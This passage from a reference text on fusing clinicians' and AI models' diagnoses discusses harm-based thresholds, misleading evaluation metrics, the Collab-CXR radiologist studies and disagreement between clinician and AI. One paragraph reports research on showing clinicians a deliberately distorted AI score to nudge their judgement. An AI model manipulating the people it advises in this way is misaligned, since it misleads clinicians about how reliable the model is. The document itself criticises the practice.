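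Other results are more favourable to clinicians. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* compared a model with radiologists on written reports of bone, joint and muscle scans. The model's first diagnosis was right more often than those of individual radiologists, but its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of their consensus. Combining several clinicians' diagnoses with a model's may therefore still help when adding one clinician's does little.

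A clinician's list could also be more valuable early in a case than after all the test results are in. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes how Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases during 2025, revealing each case in stages. HealthDay (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at the earlier stage of listing the possibilities.

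*AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) describes a Spanish study of real paediatric cases in which accuracy was highest, at 94.3%, when models had extended clinical information and worked alongside clinicians. This figure combines the effects of more information and human judgement, which require different investments. In a hospital with a strong model, a clinician's examination may still supply facts that the model lacks, even when the clinician's own list of diagnoses no longer improves the result.

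## Setting thresholds and choosing a score

Each label still needs a threshold to turn its combined score into a yes or no. The threshold should depend on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do, so it can differ a lot between a pneumothorax and an old rib fracture.

### Thresholds from harms

Suppose the combined probability of a pneumothorax is p. Calling it present does harm only if there is none, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × the harm of a false alarm. Calling it absent has an expected harm of p × the harm of a miss. "Present" is the better call when p is above:

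threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed pneumothorax is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this rule that compares each error with the correct answer for the same patient, so the harm of a miss includes only what a correct "yes" would have prevented.

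The threshold also determines how easily the model can overrule the radiologist. The next table uses Bayes' rule with the earlier figures for pneumothorax (sensitivity 0.71, assumed specificity 0.98).

| Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Model's probability needed after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
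| 30 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

With a ratio of 10, the radiologist's "yes" almost always stands, and a model probability just above 0.25 can overturn a "no". The system can therefore report a pneumothorax that is unlikely according to both the radiologist and the model.

Clinicians can more easily say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case than how many times worse one error is than another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this question to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a hospital should expect its own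 staff to disagree. The threshold also depends on the action that follows, so a second look at the X-ray justifies a lower threshold than inserting a chest drain.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Patients with a true probability of 0.40 should get a "yes", but they get a "no" because an overconfident model scores them at 0.23, which cancels the benefit of lowering the threshold from 0.5. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns against relying on fixed cost thresholds when calibration is poor. Flores and colleagues point out that calibration matters only around the threshold, so for pneumothorax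 a hospital should check it near 0.09.

The hospital should first recalibrate a weighted average like CentaurMD's, because it is not a probability. Or it can try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the least total harm. This search partly corrects for miscalibration. For ADNEX, which underestimated the risk in the patients that Van Calster and colleagues studied, the search gave a threshold of 6% instead of 10%. But for a rare label, the chosen threshold can depend on just one or two positive cases.

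Developers can also build the threshold into the model. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) describes a report-writing model that outputs yes or no for each finding before it writes the text. Training multiplies the penalty on positive cases by (1 − threshold) / threshold, so the model switches from "no" to "yes" at the chosen threshold. This method suits a system that outputs only text, but a hospital with different priorities might have to retrain the model.

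### What happens when a statistic sets the threshold

Most systems choose thresholds by optimising a statistic, which weighs misses against false alarms in a way nobody deliberately chose. CentaurMD minimises Hamming loss, which counts the two equally. If 100 patients each have a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, calling them all negative causes 30 errors on average and calling them all positive causes 70, so minimising Hamming loss means missing all 30 cases. But if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, calling them all negative does 300 units of harm and calling them all positive does 70. The problem is worst for rare diseases because few patients ever reach a probability of 0.5, the threshold that minimises Hamming loss.

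Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, often errs in the other direction. For calibrated scores, its best threshold is the frequency of the disease. Pneumothorax has a frequency of 2.2%, so a miss counts as 44 times worse than a false alarm. Airspace opacity is present in about half of the NIH chest X-rays, so the two errors count about equally. This ratio depends only on how common the finding is, so even a harmless finding gets a very low threshold if it is rare. *PulmoSight-XAI* uses this index for each of its 14 labels, but searches only from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could not choose a threshold of 0.09.

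F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive calls that are correct), is biased toward positive calls. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that the threshold with the best expected F1 is never above 0.5. If a model can't distinguish patients who have a condition from those who don't, calling everyone positive gives the best F1.

### A framework for clinicians' priorities

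Chiu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinician-Configurable FAHP-Based Ensemble Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, present a system that clinicians can adjust to their priorities. It combines five types of neural network, each trained ten times, and does not use clinicians' diagnoses. It works as follows:

1. The user compares sensitivity, specificity and precision in pairs, and the system turns the comparisons into weights. The main setting gave them weights of 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09.
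2. For each disease, the system scores the five types on the three criteria and gives the better ones more influence.
3. It combines the ten training runs, giving more influence to those with a higher net benefit (defined below).
4. It sets a threshold for each disease with Youden's index.

Each network's influence differs by disease, but the team used the same priorities for all 14 diseases and chose them without consulting a panel of clinicians. A hospital could presumably set separate priorities for pneumothorax and hernia, but the team did not test this.

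On 22,433 test X-rays, the system did no better than a plain average of the networks. The average difference in AUC was 0.000, and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was higher by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Changing the priority from sensitivity to specificity raised average specificity only from about 77.7% to 79.7%, but raised it from 74.1% to 83.9% for nodules.

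The small effect is not surprising, because the priorities only change the mix of networks, and most of the networks performed similarly. Youden's index then sets the thresholds by weighting sensitivity and specificity equally, regardless of the clinician's priorities. With these thresholds, the plain average raised about 90 false alarms for every hernia it found. Setting each disease's threshold based on its harms would be much simpler and give clinicians much more control.

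### Eight scores on ten patients

Which judge appears best also depends on the score. In the formulas below, TP is the number of correct positive calls, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

| Score | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss | wrong label decisions / all label decisions | whether the errors are misses or false alarms |
| Subset accuracy | patients with every label right / all patients | how many labels are wrong, and which |
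| Micro F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), with counts added over all labels | failure on rare labels |
| Macro F1 | the same formula for each label, then averaged | correct "no" answers and the harm of each error |
| AUC (or AUROC) | chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without, averaged over labels | bad thresholds and poor calibration |
| Mean average precision | precision at the score of each patient with the disease, averaged over those patients and then over labels | the same, and it changes with how common the disease is |
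| MMR | 2 × sensitivity × specificity / (sensitivity + specificity) | how common the disease is and the harm of each error |
| Net benefit | TP / patients − (FP / patients) × threshold / (1 − threshold), for each label | differences in seriousness between labels |

The ten patients in the next table are invented. The "Pneumothorax" and "Opacity" columns show the true labels, and the combined probabilities come from Bayes' rule with the same error rates as before.

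| Patient | Pneumothorax | Clinician | Model | Combined | Opacity | Clinician | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.94 | yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.40 | 0.16 | no | no | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.32 | 0.12 | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.20 | 0.07 | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 5 | no | no | 0.12 | 0.04 | yes | no | 0.90 | 0.63 |
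| 6 | no | no | 0.05 | 0.02 | no | yes | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 7 | no | no | 0.04 | 0.01 | no | yes | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 8 | no | no | 0.28 | 0.10 | no | no | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 9 | no | no | 0.03 | 0.01 | no | no | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 10 | no | no | 0.02 | 0.01 | no | no | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Suppose a missed pneumothorax does 10 points of harm and every other error does 1. The harm-based threshold is then 0.09 for pneumothorax and 0.5 for opacity. The results below compare these thresholds with using 0.5 for both labels. MMR pools all 20 label decisions.

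| Score | Clinician | Model, 0.5 | Model, harm-based | Combined, 0.5 | Combined, harm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Subset accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Micro F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean average precision | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
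| MMR | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Net benefit, pneumothorax | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Net benefit, opacity | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total harm (lower is better) | 13 | 21 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model has a lower Hamming loss than the clinician, but it misses both pneumothoraces and does the most harm of all. Lowering its pneumothorax threshold to 0.09 gives it the highest Hamming loss but the second-lowest harm.

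Micro F1 is the same, 0.67, for the clinician who misses one pneumothorax, the model that misses both, and the model that finds both but raises four false alarms. Macro F1 penalizes the model that misses both. But it is the same for the two versions of the combination, because one misses a pneumothorax and the other raises two false alarms, and these errors give the same F1.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, checking whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score and whether the measure either leaves harm out entirely or accounts for it properly. The review found that only F1 failed both tests, and the version in The Lancet Digital Health, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same finding. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities improved, but most summary measures of its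 yes-or-no calls, including accuracy and F1, got worse.

Subset accuracy is very strict, as *Ca-MCF* (2026) and *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) both note, because one wrong label counts as much as ten. A judge who is right 95% of the time on each of 14 labels, with independent errors, gets every label right in only 49% of patients. Subset accuracy can also favour an answer that leaves out a probable finding. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of no finding, a 30% chance of an opacity alone and a 30% chance of an opacity with a nodule. The best answer for subset accuracy is "no finding", although the patient has a 60% chance of an opacity.

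AUC and mean average precision don't depend on the threshold. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave both the same, even though no patient would then reach a threshold of 0.09. Mean average precision can also leave out the rarest labels. *Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (2025), for example, excludes any label with no positive cases in the test set.

Net benefit is most useful when compared with the results of calling everyone positive and calling no one positive. Calling all ten patients positive for pneumothorax would score 0.12, more than the clinician's 0.10. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX scores 0.443, and advanced surgery on everyone scores 0.428. At equal sensitivity, that difference would mean about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 patients. Averaging net benefit over labels is risky because it treats a missed pneumothorax and a missed opacity as equally serious. Total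 harm avoids this, but it requires the hospital to rate the harm of every error on one scale.

### Wrong on only 3% of decisions

The stacking version of CentaurMD that Zhang and colleagues tested on ECGs shows how misleading Hamming loss can be. It got only about 3% of label decisions wrong (a Hamming loss of 0.0293), but its MMR was zero. MMR is zero only if sensitivity or specificity is zero. Zero specificity would have made almost every decision wrong, so sensitivity must have been zero, which means the system didn't correctly identify a single heart disorder.

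The recordings come from *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020). Only 157 of their 4,962 label decisions are positive, so answering "no" every time would be wrong on 3.2% of decisions. The slightly lower published figure would make sense if Zhang and colleagues tested on only some of the recordings. Any table of Hamming losses should include this "always no" result for comparison.

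The run with a fixed threshold of 0.5 made the opposite error. Its Hamming loss was 0.9707, exactly 1 − 0.0293, as if it had predicted "yes" every time. Its AUC was 0.9990, so it ranked patients almost perfectly even though 97% of its decisions were wrong.

This run also casts doubt on the published MMR figures. Always answering "yes" gives a specificity of zero and therefore an MMR of zero, but the paper reports 0.056. The F1 of an "always yes" system would be about 0.057. The chest and retinal results follow a similar pattern, and one of the paper's graphs labels its MMR axis "F1-score", so the MMR column may contain macro F1. The stacking run would still have found no disease, because F1 is also zero only when no positive calls are correct.

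### AUC and yes-or-no clinicians

A clinician who answers only yes or no sorts patients into two groups. If ties count as half, the clinician's AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.98 therefore has an AUC of 0.845. The same radiologist would probably score higher by also rating their confidence, even if their diagnoses stayed the same.

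A model with an AUC of 0.89 would look better than this radiologist but might find only half of the pneumothoraces at the radiologist's specificity. Zhang and colleagues report nearly equal AUCs on chest X-rays for the radiologists (0.795) and the model (0.798), although the model made more errors. *Bridging Expertise and Data* leaves AUC and mean average precision blank for the results that include experts' answers.

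Chiu and colleagues' results show how much ranking information yes-or-no answers lose. They combined the same five types of network twice, once by averaging their probabilities and once by counting their yes-or-no votes. Balanced accuracy was almost the same (0.775 and 0.774), but the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to mean average precision, fell from 0.293 with averaging to 0.169 with voting. A single clinician's yes-or-no answer gives an even coarser ranking, because it allows only two scores, while five votes allow six.

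The same problem affects comparisons between a clinician and a combination. In the ten-patient example, the combination with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same pneumothorax calls as the clinician, but its AUC for that label is 1.00, compared with the clinician's 0.75. The better ranking could help decide who gets a CT scan first, but it doesn't improve the yes-or-no calls.

It is fairer to set the model's threshold so that its specificity matches the clinician's, then compare sensitivities. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted each group of doctors and students as a point against the model's precision–recall curve, which allows a similar comparison. But they appear to have chosen the model's thresholds by maximising F1 on the test recordings. This gives the model an advantage that the doctors didn't have, so the thresholds should be chosen using separate cases.

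### A minimum report

A hospital that compares a clinician, a model and their combination should ask for the sensitivity and specificity of each on every label, with confidence intervals. The ECG test set has only 13 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Ribeiro and colleagues' model detected ten of them, a sensitivity of 77%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 92%.

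The report also needs a score weighted by harm. A good choice is net benefit, calculated for each label across the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, and the spread of probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

Finally, the report should show results for the cases where the judges disagree. In the ten-patient example, with thresholds of 0.5, the clinician and the model disagree on five of the 20 decisions. The combination is right on four of these, the model on three and the clinician on two. All three give the same answers on the other 15, so their overall accuracies are much closer, at 90%, 85% and 80%.

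Cases in which the combination differs from both the clinician and the model should be counted separately, since clinicians are likely to question these calls most. With the harm-based threshold, the combination reports a pneumothorax in patients 2, 3 and 8, although the clinician said no and the model gave each a probability below 0.5. Of the three, only patient 2 has a pneumothorax. When a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, such calls are worth making if more than one in 11 is right.

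## What happens when clinicians do the combining themselves

With most approved medical AI tools, a clinician sees the model's output and then gives the final answer. Researchers can estimate how much weight clinicians give that output by comparing the same clinicians' answers with and without it. The Collab-CXR experiment collected such answers from 227 radiologists.

### The Collab-CXR experiment

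*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. They could report 104 findings, using a slider to give the probability of each, and they also said whether they would treat or follow up a finding. The findings form a hierarchy, so a radiologist who saw an airspace opacity could then say whether it was pneumonia, edema or something else.

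The radiologists read the X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probabilities of 14 findings from the image alone. For the reference standard, five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital read every X-ray along with the history, and a finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave it was above 50%.

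There were three versions of the experiment:

| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Same case with and without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60, each read once | no | can't show how the AI changed an answer |
| 2 | 33 | 60, each read four times | yes, at least two weeks apart | radiologists might remember a case |
| 3 | 35 | 50, each read twice | yes, always with AI second | a second look might help by itself |

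Memory was not a serious problem in Design 2. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it for the same patient in an earlier session. A hospital could therefore probably collect unaided readings from clinicians who already use an AI, if it leaves a similar gap between sessions.

### Why the AI did not help on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two broad labels, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal heart or central chest). The AI had an AUC of 0.85 on these labels, better than 78% of the radiologists. A logistic regression that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's unaided probability reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

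Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to the radiologists' error. The main measure of error was the gap between their probability and the reference standard, counted as 1 or 0. This gap averaged 0.22, and the clinical history reduced it by 4.0%. The radiologists clearly used the AI's predictions, though. Seeing one brought their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer per case.

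The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability improved the radiologists' answers when that probability was close to zero and made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. It also improved the answers of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that a finding was absent. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, since they could ignore an uninformative prediction.

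The benefit of the history may be slightly overstated. The five specialists had read the same notes, so a radiologist who also read them would tend to agree with the specialists even where the notes were misleading.

### How to tell the two errors apart

Agarwal and colleagues trace the lost gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Their model of how a radiologist updates amounts to this:

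new odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (own unaided odds)^d

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1. They also use the likelihood ratio that remains after allowing for what they have already seen in the image. To find out what radiologists actually do, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They took the cases in Designs 2 and 3, where the same radiologist had answered with and without the AI.
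2. They calculated the likelihood ratio in two ways. The independent version compares the odds of disease given the AI's probability with the odds in all patients. The correct version compares the odds given both judges' answers with the radiologist's unaided odds.
3. They estimated b and d for each version and checked which one better predicted the radiologist's answer with the AI.

A radiologist's unaided answer also varies by chance from one reading to the next. The team corrected for this by using other radiologists' answers on the same case.

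The independent version fitted far better, with a misfit statistic of 3.25, compared with about 29 and 32 for two versions that allow for the overlap. Its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists therefore used the wrong likelihood ratio, one that ignores the overlap, and gave it only about a quarter of its weight (b = 0.26).

An invented case shows how these errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the AI gives it a probability of 0.30, and the radiologist, having studied the image, gives it 0.10. In past cases with these two probabilities, 8% of patients had the finding, so the radiologist should lower the estimate slightly, to 0.08. A radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent would multiply the odds by 3.9 and raise the estimate to 0.30. With the estimated values of b and d, the radiologist would raise it to 0.17.

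In this case, giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them about the overlap, would move the answer from 0.17 towards 0.30. More trust would help mainly where the AI gives a finding a very low probability.

The team also sorted the unaided readings by how the independent update compares with the correct one. The last column gives the actual change in error once radiologists saw the AI's output.

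| Independent update | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct update | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the average shows no effect.

This explanation depends on the hard-to-check assumption that a radiologist's unaided probabilities capture everything that they and the AI both saw in the image, and the team had not preregistered this part of the analysis. But the evidence that middling predictions do harm doesn't depend on the model, because it comes directly from the randomised comparison. The team also ruled out the simpler explanation that radiologists, for fear of missing something, raise their probabilities but never lower them, because their answers improved when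 the AI's probability was near zero.

### Why most cases should go to one judge

Given these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each case: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. The third is rarely the best. When the AI's probability is near zero, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better without it.

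To find the best mix for airspace opacity, the team priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, a ratio they estimated from the radiologists' own treatment recommendations. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rises, the share of cases that need a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate mix saves $4.90 per case compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything, and its errors are less costly.

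The best division of cases would be very different if radiologists combined the information correctly. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, and a radiologist with the AI would decide the rest. The argument for keeping radiologists and the AI separate therefore depends on how radiologists now use the predictions, and better training could weaken it. The participants had only written instructions, a video and fifty example cases to learn from.

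The analysis also treats one finding at a time. On an X-ray with several possible findings, the AI's prediction might be near zero for one and uncertain for another, so the hospital would have to hide some predictions and show others or act on them automatically. CheXpert is now an old model, and a more accurate one would give fewer of the middling predictions that did harm.

### Which radiologists benefit

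An average effect of zero can also hide differences between people. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the Collab-CXR radiologists on all 15 findings that had an AI prediction. They measured error as the gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's probability and the five specialists' average. The AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

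Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and unaided error did not predict who benefited from the AI. The AI's accuracy mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', and rose by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, though the second figure comes from only 371 readings. Overestimates by the AI did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

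More accurate AI predictions helped more than less accurate ones for pneumothorax, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and some other findings, but helped less for pneumonia and consolidation. Yu and colleagues caution that case difficulty may explain part of such patterns, since they did not assign the AI's errors at random.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) seems at first to contradict both earlier results. Across all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. The gains were larger for radiologists who were less accurate without the AI, and for those who were better calibrated. "Calibrated" is used more narrowly here than elsewhere in this reference, to mean that a radiologist's average confidence in their yes-or-no answers is close to the share of those answers that are right.

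The half-point gain is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' result. The gain is measured across 15 findings instead of two, and counts only whether each probability falls on the correct side of 50%. It amounts to about 141 wrong label decisions per 100 patients instead of 149. Martin did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The disagreement about who benefits is also smaller than it looks. When Martin considers unaided accuracy alone, its association with benefit is only borderline (p = 0.052), in the same direction as the non-significant one in the earlier study. The association doubles in size once the analysis includes calibration. The likely reason is that less accurate radiologists have more mistakes for the AI to correct but also tend to be overconfident, which presumably makes them worse at judging when to take advice.

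When the analysis includes both traits, a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation lower gains 0.69 points more, and one whose calibration is one standard deviation better gains 0.49 points more. These differences are small and fragile. Neither is significant when Martin restricts the analysis to 140 radiologists from a list supplied with the earlier study, and the calibration result is no longer significant with a more conventional calibration measure.

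Giving the AI only to radiologists with a certain profile would therefore be a mistake. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. The test should measure the radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. A radiologist who happens to read a case badly the first time will probably do better the second time, even if the AI is useless. When the team deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but false association between poor unaided performance and benefit from the AI.

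### Reading first or seeing the AI first

The hospital or vendor chooses the order in which clinicians see the image and the AI's prediction, often without testing it. In *Who Goes First?*, an early experiment on this order, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. One group saw the AI's output together with the image. The other gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output and could then revise it.

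The radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, following it more closely improved their diagnoses only slightly, because they also copied its mistakes. The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The two groups took about the same time.

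The groups were small, and Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which experts had disagreed, so the size of these effects may differ in ordinary work. Still, the results suggest that the best order depends on whether the clinician or a formula combines the judgements. When clinicians make the final decision, answering before they see the AI's advice can make them less likely to use good advice. Their reluctance to revise does no harm when a formula does the combining, because the formula needs only their first answer. Collecting that answer took no extra time in this experiment.

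### Showing or hiding the score

Another choice is whether to show the AI's prediction at all. The Collab-CXR results suggest hiding middling predictions, but a radiologist who knows this rule would infer from a missing prediction that the AI is uncertain. That may be harmless or even helpful. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they learned that the AI had passed a case to them but did not see its prediction.

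A more troubling option is to show a distorted score. In a simulation based on people's real answers in two everyday tasks, judging art and detecting sarcasm, the best distortion raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Gao and colleagues themselves warn that such methods risk manipulating human judgement. In a hospital, a distorted score would also mislead clinicians about how reliable the model is, which seems a serious harm to accept for a one-point gain.

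Their system decides both whether to ask a person and what to show them. For the Collab-CXR data, it chooses between the AI alone, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction:

1. A neural network takes a numerical summary of the X-ray, the AI's probability and the label, and predicts how good the answer would be under each option.
2. The hospital sets a cost for a radiologist's time.
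3. The system picks the option with the highest expected score after subtracting that cost.

If the cost changes, only the last two steps have to be repeated. The deferral methods described earlier usually need retraining for this.

The team trained the system on 259 X-rays from Design 1 and tested it on 65 others. The score is 1 minus the gap between the final probability and the reference standard, and all results below have the cost subtracted. The "one option for both labels" column shows the best single option in training. The last column, calculated from the published test scores, gives the better of the AI alone and the assisted radiologist for each label.

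| Cost of a radiologist | Label | Read by a radiologist | System | One option for both labels | One option per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 94% | 0.795 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 78% | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 54% | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 2% | 0.767 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 8% | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.721 |
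| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The system matches or beats the single option in every row, and at costs of 0.10 or more both use only the AI. But much of the advantage comes from treating the two labels differently. A fixed rule that uses the assisted radiologist for opacity and the AI alone for cardiomediastinal abnormality achieves about half of the gain when a radiologist costs nothing, about four fifths at a cost of 0.02, and slightly more than the full gain at 0.05. This comparison slightly favours the fixed rule, because its options were chosen using the test results. Even so, a hospital should try one fixed option per label before it builds anything more complex.

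The system seems able to find individual cases where a radiologist helps. At a cost of 0.05, it sent only five of the 65 X-rays to a radiologist for opacity, and their scores rose by about 0.30 each. With so few images, this result needs repeating. The share read by a radiologist combines readings made with and without the AI's prediction, so it doesn't show how often hiding the prediction was the better choice.

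### Why a formula for unaided answers stops working

A hospital might measure its radiologists' sensitivity and specificity without the AI, fit a fusion formula to those figures, and then let the radiologists see the AI's score before they answer. The formula would give wrong results, because those figures don't apply to answers influenced by the AI's score.

Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 0.30 probability of pneumothorax, so 300 of the patients have one. If the radiologist has the sensitivity of 0.71 and specificity of 0.98 given earlier, and their errors are independent of the model's, they will give 213 correct "yes" answers and 14 false alarms unaided. Suppose the radiologist then sees the 0.30 and changes 100 answers from "no" to "yes", 30 of them correctly.

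| Radiologist's "yes" answers | With pneumothorax | Without | Share correct | Formula's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the score | 213 | 14 | 94% | 0.94 |
| After seeing the score | 243 | 84 | 74% | 0.94 |

The formula still multiplies the odds by 35.5 after a "yes", although the correct factor has fallen to 6.75. It now counts the score twice, once directly and once through the radiologist's answer. For low scores, the error can go the other way. If the model gives 0.02 and the radiologist still says "yes" after seeing it, that answer is probably stronger evidence than an unaided "yes", because the radiologist gave it despite the low score.

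A hospital could refit the formula to aided answers, but it would then need the radiologist's error rates at different AI scores, which the independence assumption was meant to avoid. Those rates would also go out of date whenever the vendor changed the model or the display, or the radiologists' trust in the model changed.

It is safer to fuse only the radiologist's first, unaided answer. The radiologist can still revise it afterwards, and the hospital can compare the first answer, the revised answer and the fused result. Even then, Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may respond strategically if they know a machine will combine their report with its own signal. For instance, a radiologist who distrusts the model might exaggerate their confidence to outweigh it.

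### Who has the final word

When the fused result contradicts the clinician, someone has to decide which answer goes into the report. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) distinguish three positions in the debate.

One view is that clinicians should defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a practitioner who wants to hold the best-supported belief should follow a system that knows more, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that are similarly confident but disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. They find deferring reasonable because the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

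The opposite position is that clinicians should be able to overrule the AI, for instance when they can't verify its output. The European Union's AI Act and several ethical guidelines make similar demands. Kempt and Nagel propose a third option, which is to refer disagreements between the clinician and the AI to another physician.

Pozzi and colleagues think that each of these can be right in some situations but that none works as a general rule. Deference can lead to over-reliance, and it leaves clinicians answerable for decisions whose reasons they can't reconstruct. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. The disagreement is about treatment, not diagnosis, and the patient's fears and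 experience matter to that choice in a way the AI may be unable to process. Pozzi and colleagues add that both sides may be wrong or partly right, and that a disagreement can be useful even if it is never resolved.

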